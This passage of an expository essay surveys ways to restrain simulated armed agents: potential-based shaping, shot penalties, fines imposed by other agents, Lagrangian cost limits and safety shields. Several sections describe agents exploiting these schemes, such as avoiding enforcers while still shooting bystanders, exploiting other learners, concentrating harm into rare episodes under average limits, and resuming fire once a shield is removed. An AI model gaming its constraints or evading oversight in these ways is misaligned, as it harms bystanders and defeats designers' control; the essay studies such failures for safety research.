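Designers also add terms to a reward to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*. These terms can accidentally change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that provably does not. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds this term to the reward at each step:

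F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the agent gains points when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses them when it moves back. Over an episode, the potential added when the agent enters a state cancels the potential subtracted when it leaves. With discounting, the factor γ in the shaping term ensures that these amounts still cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, shaping adds only −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, to the return. The agent's actions can't change this amount, so every policy's return from that starting state shifts equally and the best policy remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any shaping term without this form changes the best policy in some environment.

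A penalty meant to deter cannot take the form of a change in potential. Suppose a designer sets the potential at −5 times the number of shots fired so far. Without discounting, each shot subtracts 5 points, just as a penalty would. But the potential returns to zero at the end of the episode, so the agent gets all its points back, whereas a penalty deters only because the lost points are not returned.

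The evasion policy of Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues uses a potential equal to the distance from the enemy divided by the size of the map. On a map 100 km across, an agent that moves from 20 km to 30 km away from the enemy gains 0.1, and it loses 0.1 if it moves back. A penalty for closeness would instead reduce the agent's reward at every step it stayed near the enemy.

The printed formula leaves out γ, so the theorem does not strictly apply with discounting. The omission adds a bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at each step, which rewards the agent for staying far away. That suits an evasion policy, but it shows how a small change to a shaping term can give the agent a new incentive.

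### When the penalty comes before the skill

A penalty can also fail because the agent has not yet learned enough to respond to it well. Early versions of Lample and Chaplot's Doom agent fired constantly, since an enemy might cross the line of fire. They kept firing when the penalty for using ammunition was small and never fired when it was large. Lample and Chaplot concluded that the agents could not detect enemies accurately.

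Suppose a shot is worth 1 point when an enemy is in view and nothing otherwise, and an enemy is in view 20% of the time. An agent that cannot tell whether an enemy is in view learns that a shot is worth 0.2 points on average. It always fires if the penalty is 0.1 per shot and never fires if the penalty is 0.3. No penalty will make it fire only at enemies. An agent that can recognise enemies would fire only at them with either penalty.

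Lample and Chaplot therefore solved the problem by training the network to predict whether an enemy was on the screen, alongside its main task, rather than by finding a better penalty. Detection accuracy reached 90% within a few hours, and the agent performed much better in every scenario they tried.

Poor aim causes a similar problem. Suppose a hit earns 10 points and each shot loses 2, so that firing raises the score on average only if more than 20% of shots hit. A skilled agent that hits 80% of the time would gain an average of 6 points per shot. A beginner that hits 5% of the time would lose 1.5, so training lowers its estimate of the value of firing before it has had enough practice to improve. After that, it fires only when the exploration rule picks a random action, and it may never learn to aim.

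As in Gathering, an agent can seem restrained only because it hasn't yet learned to aim. The agent also won't shoot monsters, which is a more immediate problem for a designer who wants it to shoot them and spare bystanders.

Learning to shoot is difficult even without a penalty. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021) point out that killing an enemy in Doom takes several shots, especially with the starting pistol, so an agent that explores at random seldom earns a reward. They tried giving 0.1 points for each hit and forcing the agent to shoot during training whenever an enemy was under the crosshair. These aids helped significantly only when combined with separate networks for navigation and combat.

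Li, Zuo and colleagues had their agent imitate 20 successful flights by a rule-based pilot. In every test, it hit opponents that flew straight. Two standard algorithms trained on the same reward without these examples never hit them. A third hit them in 99% of tests, so the 6-point launch penalty alone cannot explain the failures.

A designer can also start with a small penalty and raise it once the agent has learned to aim. But the agent then becomes good at shooting before the penalty gives it much incentive to hold back.

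### Whether a penalty is only a price

Some critics object to penalties of any size. They argue that a penalty turns a forbidden act into one that the agent may commit if the reward outweighs the penalty. The best-known evidence from people is *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of parents who picked up their children late from day care.

Ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, took part in a 20-week study. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under 3 US dollars, for parents who were more than 10 minutes late. The other four did not. At the centres with the fine, the number of late parents rose over the next few weeks to almost twice the original level. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but the number of late parents stayed at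 the higher level.

Gneezy and Rustichini discuss more than one explanation. Parents may have felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine made the extra time seem like a service they could buy. Or they may not have known how the centre would respond to lateness, and learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen.

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) had already distinguished prices from sanctions in law. A price is what someone pays to do something permitted, and a sanction is what the law imposes for doing something forbidden. When a price rises, people do somewhat less of the activity. A sanction makes the cost jump as soon as conduct becomes unlawful, so most people obey the law even if the sanction becomes somewhat larger or smaller. Cooter favours prices when officials can measure the harm, and sanctions when they know which conduct to require but cannot measure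 the harm accurately.

The part of the objection about guilt does not apply to an agent that learns only from reward. It has no guilt for a penalty to displace, and no earlier fear of something worse. (A model trained on human text might be different, since it could have learned to associate a fee with permission.) For a reward maximiser, a higher penalty can never make the best policy more costly. Suppose policy A is best with weight λ, and policy B is best with a higher weight μ. Write R for a policy's expected return from the task and C for its expected total cost:

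R(A) − λC(A) ≥ R(B) − λC(B)

R(B) − μC(B) ≥ R(A) − μC(A)

Adding the two lines gives (μ − λ)(C(A) − C(B)) ≥ 0. Since μ is larger than λ, B's cost cannot exceed A's. Setting λ to zero covers the introduction of a penalty, as in the day-care centres. A new penalty therefore cannot raise the best policy's cost, whereas the parents came late more often after the fine was introduced.

The proof assumes a single agent in a fixed environment, with the penalty discounted at the same rate as the reward. Imperfect training may not find the best policy, and other agents that are still learning can change which policy is best. The proof covers only what the designer penalized. A penalty per shot cannot increase the number of shots under the best policy, but it could lead the agent to fire fewer, more damaging shots.

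The part of the objection about pricing does apply to simulated agents. In the orchard with 50-step absences, an agent that loses 5 points per shot will attack every time, because each attack gains it more than the 10 points it loses. A designer can copy the sudden jump in cost that Cooter describes, as the Doom scenario Basic Notifications does by deducting 44 points for killing the wrong monster. But the agent will still kill that monster whenever doing so gains it more than 44 points.

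Cooter's advice suggests penalizing harm where the simulator can measure it. A designer who knows only that the agent must never shoot a bystander has to set a penalty larger than any possible gain, and larger still if it applies only to detected shots. If every shot carries a penalty that large, the agent may never learn to use the weapon, even where the designer wants it to.

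## Third view: other agents should impose the fines

On the third view, the designer gives simulated agents a way to fine one another, and the agents work out among themselves what to fine. A designer who sets the penalties directly has to list the harmful acts in advance and put a number on each. People learn much of their restraint from how others react to them, and simulated agents could learn it in a similar way. According to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, norms work better when people enforce them. Informal rules about how to punish also vary widely between societies, which suggests that people learn those rules too.

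### Two games in which selfish agents fail

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave each of five agents a *fining beam*. A hit takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. An apple is worth 1 point, so one fine cancels the reward from 50 apples. The target stays in the game, unlike a tagged player in Gathering. An agent that is still learning to aim loses no points when it misses, only time.

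The agents played two games. One of them, *Harvest*, resembles the orchard of Perolat and colleagues. An apple's chance of growing back at each step is 5% with three or more apples nearby, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. If leaving an apple unpicked lets three more grow later, and the five agents share those equally, the agent that waited gets 0.6 apples instead of 1, so a selfish agent picks the apple at once. When all five agents do this, they strip the patch and no apples grow back.

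In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field, and a river elsewhere on the map fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and each episode starts with too much waste for any to grow, so no agent can eat until at least one cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the field, where others eat the apples that its work produces.

Ordinary agents, each trained on its own reward, failed in both games even though they had the beam. The shooter loses a point immediately for each hit, whereas any benefit from deterring the target comes later and goes mostly to the other agents.

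### A motive for punishing

Hughes and colleagues gave some agents a reason to fire, which they took from an economic model of people who dislike unequal outcomes. An agent with *inequity aversion* loses points when others have more than it does, and also when it has more than others. The researchers liken these two losses to envy and guilt. For agent i in a group of N agents:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

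Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, and each sum runs over all the other agents j. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead of the agent, and the second adds up how far it is ahead of them. The weights α and β set how much each kind of inequality matters. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Agents collect apples at different moments, so they compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

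An invented example shows why envy makes an agent fire. It treats the game as a single round and leaves out guilt. The agent has 2 apples, one rival has 10 and the other three have 2 each, so the agent's adjusted reward is 2 − (5/4) × 8 = −8. If it fines the leader, the leader drops to −40 and the agent to 1, which puts the other three ahead of it by 1 each. Its adjusted reward becomes 1 − (5/4) × 3 = −2.75. Firing therefore raises the agent's adjusted reward by 5.25, whereas a selfish agent would lose a point.

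The charge for a hit determines whether the agent enforces anything. With no charge, it would gain from fining a rival with even the slightest lead. At 1 point, it gains from fining the leader only if the leader is more than 3.8 apples ahead. At 20 points, a fine would never be worthwhile, however far ahead the leader was. The fine would narrow the leader's lead over the agent by at most 30 points, but the agent would lose 20 points, which would put the other three 20 points ahead of it. With these numbers, enforcement stops once the charge exceeds about 10 points.

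### One enforcer was enough in Harvest

In Harvest, aversion to being ahead helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. Aversion to falling behind helped much more, and one agent with it was enough to police the other four. One may have been enough because picking an apple stops being worthwhile once the chance of a fine exceeds 1 in 50.

This enforcer fines agents that are ahead of it, without any knowledge of which apples the group should leave. In Harvest, the agents that are ahead tend to be the ones overharvesting at that moment. When the researchers delayed the signal for falling behind, effective policing did not develop. The enforcer would also fine an agent that got ahead harmlessly, for instance by finding a shorter route to the apples.

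Each fine removes 51 points from the group's total, and Hughes and colleagues report that the group lost huge amounts of its gains to fines.

Cleanup gave the opposite result. When all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned the river, and the group earned a large return without losing it to fines. But most of the group had to share this aversion, because selfish agents could exploit those that had it. Aversion to falling behind did not help. Hughes and colleagues explain that a fine discourages what an agent is doing but doesn't make cleaning more attractive. Holding fire, like leaving an apple unpicked, only requires an agent not to act, so Harvest is the better guide to restraint with a weapon.

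### The same beam can enforce a rule or do harm

The fining beam takes 50 points from any agent it hits, including one that has left every scarce apple alone. Whether it enforces restraint depends on whom the agents have a reason to hit.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) varied that reason. Eight agents at a time ate berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds was poisonous, and from 100 steps after eating one, an agent got only 1 point for every berry. An agent that shot another lost 20 points, and its target lost 35. In some versions the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it was marked by a change of colour that the others could see. Shooting a marked agent removed the mark and gave the shooter 35 points, a net gain of 15 after the 20-point loss.

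With no taboo, the shooter lost reward with every hit, and the agents gave up the beam fastest. They also never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the poison took effect too late for them to connect it with eating the berry. With the taboo, they first became good at hitting marked agents and only then began to avoid the berry. Ignoring the poison's effect, eating the berry stops being worthwhile when the chance of being hit exceeds 4/35, or about 11%, so the agents had little reason to comply until the others could aim.

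Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo on a harmless berry. The extra rule gave agents more practice at enforcement, and they ended up eating less poison. Some groups with only one taboo relapsed into firing at unmarked agents, but groups with two did not. The second taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, because every justified hit still lowered that total by 20 points. The 2022 journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, likewise concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general.

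This experiment only partly fits the third view. The agents learned to enforce the rules, but the simulator determined which berries were taboo and who had broken the rules.

### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents make that decision. Each agent has a second neural network that predicts whether the group would punish the behavior the agent sees in another. This network trains on a public record of every time one agent was in range to hit another. A hit counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval. The agent receives a bonus for firing when its network predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for firing when it predicts approval.

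The beam follows the marking rule from Melting Pot. A first hit freezes and marks the target, and a second removes it for a while and deducts 10 points. Agents also have a selfish reason to use the beam, since a frozen rival cannot compete for food.

In the berry-planting game Allelopathic Harvest, berries of a given colour grow faster when that colour fills more of the field, so agents gain by agreeing on one colour. Each agent's colour shows what it last planted, but often turns grey when it has been eating instead of planting. Agents with the second network were better at settling on one colour and earned more, even after their losses from punishment. They fired the beam about as often as ordinary agents, so the improvement must have come from how they used it. They also earned more in a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, but in that game they fired more often than ordinary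 agents.

Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves still did better than ordinary ones, though not as well as those with the full public record. Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the second network from learning after 50 million steps, because otherwise returns rose early and then fell. One explanation they consider is that once punishment stops agents from committing an offence, the network gets no more examples of it and may lose what it learned about the group punishing it.

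### Incentives that agents learn to give

Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning have difficulty discovering deterrence for themselves. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, point out that a payment to another agent changes that agent's behaviour only after it has learned from the payment, often several episodes later. But the payer's training credits an action only with what follows in the same episode. An agent that imposes a fine would likewise get no credit for deterrence that appears in later episodes.

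Their agents therefore each have a separate network that decides how much reward to give the others. After the others update their policies, each agent calculates how the rewards it gave affected those updates, and how the changed behaviour affected its own reward. It then adjusts how much it gives, with a penalty for giving. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and gave it rewards. Together they earned almost as much as agents trained centrally on their joint reward.

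This method uses payments rather than fines, but it shows that agents can learn to influence each other without a built-in dislike of inequality. They can also learn to exploit each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent using this method paid an ordinary learner to cooperate while defecting itself. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent such misuse.

Fixed fines also have the same break-even problem as a designer's fixed penalties. A fine of 50 deters an agent from picking a 1-point apple but does little to deter it if apples become worth 100. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) avoid this by letting agents exchange the differences between their rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this from its own average reward and sends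 back the difference, which adjusts both agents' rewards.

In their prisoner's dilemma, both agents get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and its victim gets −3. If the same agent keeps defecting while the other cooperates, the victim reports a difference of −3, which lowers the defector's reward to −3 and raises the victim's to 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. If all the rewards become ten times larger, so does the adjustment.

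Altmann and colleagues changed the scale of rewards during training in four ways. Their method kept agents cooperating, though cooperation dipped briefly when rewards came close to zero. A rival method with fixed payments usually deteriorated under these changes, but did about as well as theirs when rewards stayed the same. Inequity-averse agents also did poorly in several of these tests, but they had no fining beam, so the result does not contradict what Hughes and colleagues found in Harvest. The new method requires agents to report their rewards truthfully, and a false report can penalize an agent that has done nothing wrong.

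### Language models as enforcers

Language models already have tendencies from earlier training, so experiments with them can test whether agents will pay to enforce a rule they weren't trained to enforce. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a game in which each could contribute up to 20 tokens to a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each contributed token benefited the group but returned less than one token to its giver. In every round, agents could join a group that allowed sanctions, where a member could spend 1 token to reward another member with 1 token or fine them 3.

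Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment, but its ratio of punishments to rewards was 0.06, compared with 1.66 for people. o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, contributed 5.4 tokens on average and gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of cases. Cooperation among these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, evidently did not depend on fines.

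Models that do punish may choose the wrong target. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), some models fined the most conspicuous contributor at the start, before they had any history to react to. A model with 32 billion parameters tended to fine low contributors instead. The models hardly retaliated, whereas people punished for free-riding often strike back. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it imposed in the next stayed between −0.13 and 0.12. The absence of feuds reduces the losses from enforcement, but fining contributors discourages the behaviour the group needs.

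### Who pays for enforcement

An agent that punishes bears a cost, while everyone benefits from the better behaviour that results. As Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note, a rational agent might prefer to let others do the punishing. Each experiment needed something to overcome this:

| Experiment | Cost to the punisher | Loss to the target | Reason to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 1 point per hit | 50 points | Aversion to falling behind |
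| Köster and colleagues | 20 points per hit | 35 points | 35 points for hitting a marked agent |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Time, plus a loss for firing when the group would not | Freeze, then removal and 10 points | Bonus for punishing as the group does |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 1 token | 3 tokens | Habits from the model's earlier training |

In the first three experiments, the designer supplied the motive, so designers still have to choose numbers under the third view. They choose a few settings that govern how agents respond to one another, instead of a separate penalty for every offence. This can be worthwhile when offences are hard to list, and Harvest shows that not every agent needs the motive. But the settings can still be wrong, as in the invented example with a 20-point charge.

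### What the group chooses to enforce

Groups can also settle on bad norms. In Allelopathic Harvest, half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, yet some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happen to plant blue early in training and punish those who don't, they learn to treat planting blue as the norm. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for modelling human societies, which have such norms too, but it doesn't help a designer who wants agents to spare bystanders.

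Bystanders are especially vulnerable under this scheme. Someone without a beam cannot fine anyone, and agents that lose nothing when a bystander is shot have little reason to fine the shooter. Since not firing counts as approval, the agents' networks would learn that the group approves of such shots. To protect bystanders, the designer would have to give at least some agents a reason to care about them.

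### Learning only to avoid the punisher

A fined agent may just learn to stay away from the enforcer. Hughes and colleagues reply that avoiding the enforcer may itself be cooperative, as in Harvest, where an agent that keeps its distance also leaves the nearby apples alone. This reply works because the enforcer is close to what needs protection. An agent can avoid the fines and still shoot bystanders if it does so where no enforcer can reach it.

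Marks make this kind of evasion harder. In Köster and colleagues' game, an offender stays marked until another agent hits it, so an agent that did not see the offence can still punish the offender later. But the simulator can apply the mark only if the designer has specified what counts as an offence.

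## Fourth view: harm should be a limit, not a price

A penalty leaves an agent free to do harm whenever the gain is larger than the penalty. On the fourth view, the designer should instead state how much harm is acceptable, and the learning algorithm should find the penalty that keeps the agent within that limit. For example, the designer of the orchard might allow five shots per episode without having to decide how many apples a shot is worth.

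### The constrained problem

Researchers call this set-up a *constrained Markov decision process*, and they usually trace it to a 1999 book of that name by Eitan Altman. The environment produces two numbers at each step, a reward r and a cost c, and the problem keeps them apart. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write it as:

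maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the *cost limit*. A policy over the limit is unacceptable however many apples it collects. Among the policies within the limit, the best one collects the most apples, so an agent that already complies gains nothing by reducing its cost further. A designer can also set several limits, each on a different cost.

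### How training finds the penalty

The most common way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty that changes during training. The weight on cost is now called the *multiplier*, λ. In each round, the agent plays some episodes with its current policy, and the algorithm measures their average cost. It then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d))

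The step size K sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. The multiplier rises if the cost was above the limit and falls if the cost was below, but it stops at zero because a negative multiplier would reward harm. The algorithm then trains the policy on r − λc, treating λ as an ordinary penalty, and starts the next round.

Suppose an agent in the orchard averages 41 shots per episode, the limit is 5 and K is 0.01. The multiplier rises by 0.01 × (41 − 5) = 0.36, so the agent now loses another 0.36 points per shot. With 25-step absences, the break-even penalty was 3.75 per shot. If the agent kept firing at the same rate, a multiplier that started at zero would pass 3.75 after 11 updates, and attacking would stop being worthwhile.

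With 50-step absences, where the break-even penalty was 10, the algorithm would keep raising the multiplier until it passed 10, and the designer would not need to change the limit. Rescaling the reward also causes no difficulty in principle because, as Stooke and colleagues point out, multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged and multiplies the right λ by the same constant.

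The multiplier adapts only while training continues. An agent trained with 25-step absences and then moved to a field with 50-step absences keeps its old policy, just as it would after training with a fixed penalty.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

The multiplier responds slowly because it is a running total of past violations. It keeps rising as the agent gradually fires less, and peaks when the cost falls to the limit of 5. The agent then fires even less, perhaps 2 shots per episode. The multiplier now falls by only 0.03 per update, so undoing a single rise of 0.36 takes 12 updates. Eventually attacks become worthwhile again, the cost climbs back over the limit, and the cycle repeats.

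Control engineers know the same swings from devices that respond only to accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues borrowed the engineers' usual remedy, a *PID controller*, whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (accumulated excess) + K_D × (latest rise in cost)

The integral term, in the middle, is the old multiplier. The proportional term depends only on the present excess over the limit. With K_P = 0.05, it adds 1.8 when the agent fires 41 shots and nothing when it fires 5, so part of the penalty disappears as soon as the agent complies. The derivative term ignores falls in cost but adds weight whenever the cost is rising, even below the limit, so it can act before a violation happens.

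Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which hazards often lie between the robot and its goal. With the ordinary Lagrangian method, the cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most of the environments. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept returns high. A much larger step size also removed it, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and returns were lower.

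Others have had less success with the controller. *Saute RL* (2022) compared the PID version with an ordinary Lagrangian method on Safety Gym and similar tasks and found no significant difference, even after considerable tuning.

### Why a limit is easier to state

Supporters of limits argue that designers usually have in mind an acceptable level of harm, not a rate at which reward offsets it. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on video game characters at the game company Ubisoft. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time.

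They first tried penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, many of the weights worked. With the lava requirement added, 2 of the 49 combinations of weights produced a character that met both requirements and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

Roy and colleagues then limited how often each event could happen. If the cost is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the event's frequency, and a designer can set a limit on it without knowing the scale of the reward. For an armed character, the limit might be "fires in at most 1% of steps". When Roy and colleagues imposed five such requirements separately, the Lagrangian method met each one.

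Under all five limits together, the character complied with every limit but failed at its task. The researchers then added a requirement that it reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and it succeeded while respecting the other limits. This matters for weapons because an agent can satisfy any limit on shots by never firing. If the designer wants the agent to fire sometimes, training has to keep enough weight on the task for the agent to discover firing.

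Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally against fixed penalties in deep learning. They recommend penalties for mild preferences and limits for requirements that must always be met. One of their reasons is accountability. A designer who lowers a penalty weight can present the change as routine tuning, whereas raising a limit from 5 shots to 10 openly relaxes the requirement.

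Another reason to use a limit instead of a penalty is that finding a suitable penalty weight can take many training runs. In a classification task, Ramirez and colleagues required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of 70%. The Lagrangian method came that close with 15 of the same 20 values as its step size. Its classifier was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the classifier trained with the penalty that came nearest to it. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. Their task also involved no agent acting over time, so Roy and colleagues' result is more relevant to simulated weapons.

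The evidence from deep learning is mixed. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) reports that simple penalties had given better results than Lagrangian methods in networks for image analysis, despite the theoretical advantages of Lagrangian methods. Ramirez and colleagues accept that Lagrangian methods can oscillate or diverge, but see this as a reason to improve them.

Their most technical argument is that sometimes no penalty weight gives the right answer. An invented example shows how this happens. An agent can choose among three plans for an episode:

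| Plan | Apples gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 |
| Limited attack | 4 | 5 |
| Full attack | 10 | 10 |

With a limit of 5, the limited attack is the best single plan. For an agent to choose it under a penalty, the plan's score of 4 − 5λ would have to exceed both 0, the score for holding fire, and 10 − 10λ, the score for a full attack. The first condition requires λ below 0.8 and the second requires λ above 1.2, so no value of λ works. As λ rises past 1, the agent switches directly from a full attack to holding fire.

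### What a single reward cannot express

The agent in this example can do better than the limited attack by choosing at random, with equal probability, between a full attack and holding fire. It then gains 5 apples on average, at an average cost of 5. No other policy within the limit gains as much, so the best policy has to randomise.

An ordinary reward never requires an agent to randomize, because an unconstrained decision process always has a best policy that picks a definite action in each state. In the example, with a penalty weight of exactly 1, holding fire, a full attack and every mixture of the two all score zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer the mixture that meets the limit.

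Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier is enough. The reward hypothesis is Richard Sutton's proposal that maximising a single accumulated reward can capture all goals and purposes. Constrained problems challenge it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, showed that some tasks have no suitable reward function, and how to determine whether one exists for certain kinds of task. Bowling, Martin and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

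Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no reward defined over the same states and actions can rank all policies in the same order as a constrained objective, except in degenerate cases, such as a limit that every policy meets.

The order matters because training rarely finds the best policy. Suppose one policy gains 100 apples at a cost of 50, and another gains 5 at a cost of 5. Under a cost limit of 5, only the second is acceptable. Under a penalty weight of 1, the first scores 50 and the second scores 0, so a training run that ended with the first policy would look like a success.

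This theorem still allows for rewards that produce restraint. Skalse and Abate also note that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward makes it optimal. A reward can therefore express a definite rule, such as never shooting bystanders, but the designer may need to know a good deal about the desired policy to write that reward.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for a wider class of goals that includes constrained problems. The proof rules out *stationary* rewards, which stay the same over time. The Lagrangian method avoids this restriction by changing the multiplier λ during training, though it may still not settle on the right mixture. In Szepesvári's simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, the policy kept jumping between the two extremes when the multiplier changed more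 slowly than the policy, and converged slowly when the multiplier changed faster. Stooke and colleagues, however, cite proofs of convergence, under certain assumptions, that rely on the multiplier changing more slowly, so designers have conflicting guidance on how fast to change it.

Even a correct mixture may be unwelcome because, as Szepesvári observes, randomisation is hard to defend where people demand accountability and explanations. An extreme case would be an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to launch a full attack. But if we consider only policies without randomness, checking whether any of them meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large problems.

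### What an average limit permits

A limit of 5 on the average cost allows 5 shots in every episode, but it also allows 500 shots in one episode out of 100 if the agent doesn't shoot in the others. When harm increases its reward, the agent has no incentive to do less harm than the limit allows, and it will tend to shoot where each shot adds the most reward.

A designer who looks only at the average cost can miss the most harmful episodes. *Saute RL* reports results for a Safety Gym task in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals. Under the PID method, the average cost during training was 13.72, but the highest-cost tenth of episodes had costs of 48 or more, and the highest-cost hundredth had costs of 83 or more.

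Somebody also has to choose the limit. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier project whose researchers first had to train an agent without limits to learn what range of costs to expect. A limit on frequency, such as "at most 1% of steps", is easier to interpret, but choosing it still requires a judgement about how much shooting to accept. Like a penalty per shot, a limit on shots ignores who is hit.

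The hardest objection to this view is that the multiplier is itself a price. Ramirez and colleagues show that each policy update is the same as it would be under a penalty equal to the current λ, and that a fixed penalty is the special case in which λ never changes. In the orchard with 25-step absences, the multiplier would end up close to 3.75, the number a designer using a fixed penalty would have had to find. The agent receives a reward of the same form, r − λc, either way.

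That objection defeats any claim that a limit gives the agent a sense of prohibition. A limit still has a practical advantage, because the algorithm adjusts the penalty in response to measured harm. A fixed penalty just below the break-even point stays too low, whereas the Lagrangian method would raise the multiplier when harm exceeded the limit.

### Limits that allow no harm

One way to avoid the problem of averages is to set the limit at zero. Cost cannot be negative, so an average of zero means that the agent does harm with probability zero. But the designer has to know that some harmless policy can do the task. Roy and colleagues deliberately gave an agent an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground. With the standard method, the multiplier grew without end and the agent's performance collapsed.

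A limit of zero also depends on training episodes that contain the harm. If an agent hits a bystander once in 100 episodes, the average cost is 0.01, and a step size of 0.01 raises the multiplier by 0.0001 per update. At that rate, the multiplier would take 10,000 updates to rise by 1. If the harm occurs once in 100,000 episodes, a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 99% chance of missing it.

Designers can also limit the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 1%, instead of the average over all episodes. This is called a *conditional value at risk* constraint. On the car task, one such method had an average cost of 1.02, with a cost of zero at the 90th percentile but still 39 at the 99th. The designer has to decide what share of episodes counts as worst, and the algorithm needs enough episodes to estimate rare outcomes.

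*Saute RL* goes further and aims to keep the cost within a budget in practically every episode. It adds the remaining budget to the state, so the agent can act differently once the budget runs out. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes the states are unchanged. On the car task, the average cost fell to 0.22 and the 99th percentile to zero, while the task score was 2.81, compared with 2.91 for the PID method. The designer must be able to measure cost as it accumulates within an episode.

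The strictest option is to remove the harmful action, as in the Doom scenario Take Cover, which has no attack button. A designer who does this needs to know in advance that the agent will never have a good reason to fire.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe a *shield*, which checks the agent's decisions and blocks an action only when it would break a rule. The designer writes the rule, such as "never fire while a bystander is in the line of the beam", in a formal logic. An algorithm then builds the shield from the rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield works with any learning algorithm because it uses only the agent's inputs and outputs. In all the scenarios that Alshiekh and colleagues tried, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better.

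They say the method's main drawback is that it needs a model. Someone has to know, at least roughly, which actions are unsafe in which situations. For a beam that hits instantly, the positions of the agents and walls may be enough. For a missile that flies for several minutes, as in BVR Gym, the shield would also have to predict whether an airliner could enter its path. Researchers are still working to relax this requirement, for example by learning the model, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

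A shield blocks an agent's harmful actions, but the agent may learn little restraint from it. If a blocked shot doesn't affect the reward, the agent has no incentive to stop attempting it and may fire as soon as the shield is gone. A designer who wants the policy itself to hold fire would have to add a penalty for blocked attempts.

### Robots trained under limits

Researchers now apply limits to robots controlled by *vision-language-action models*, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. SafeVLA, a 2025 method, adds safety constraints to the reinforcement learning that trains such a model. *VLSA* (2025) argues that this makes safety a soft objective and leaves the trained robot with no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary. It instead adds a separate layer that enforces constraints while the robot operates and requires no further training.

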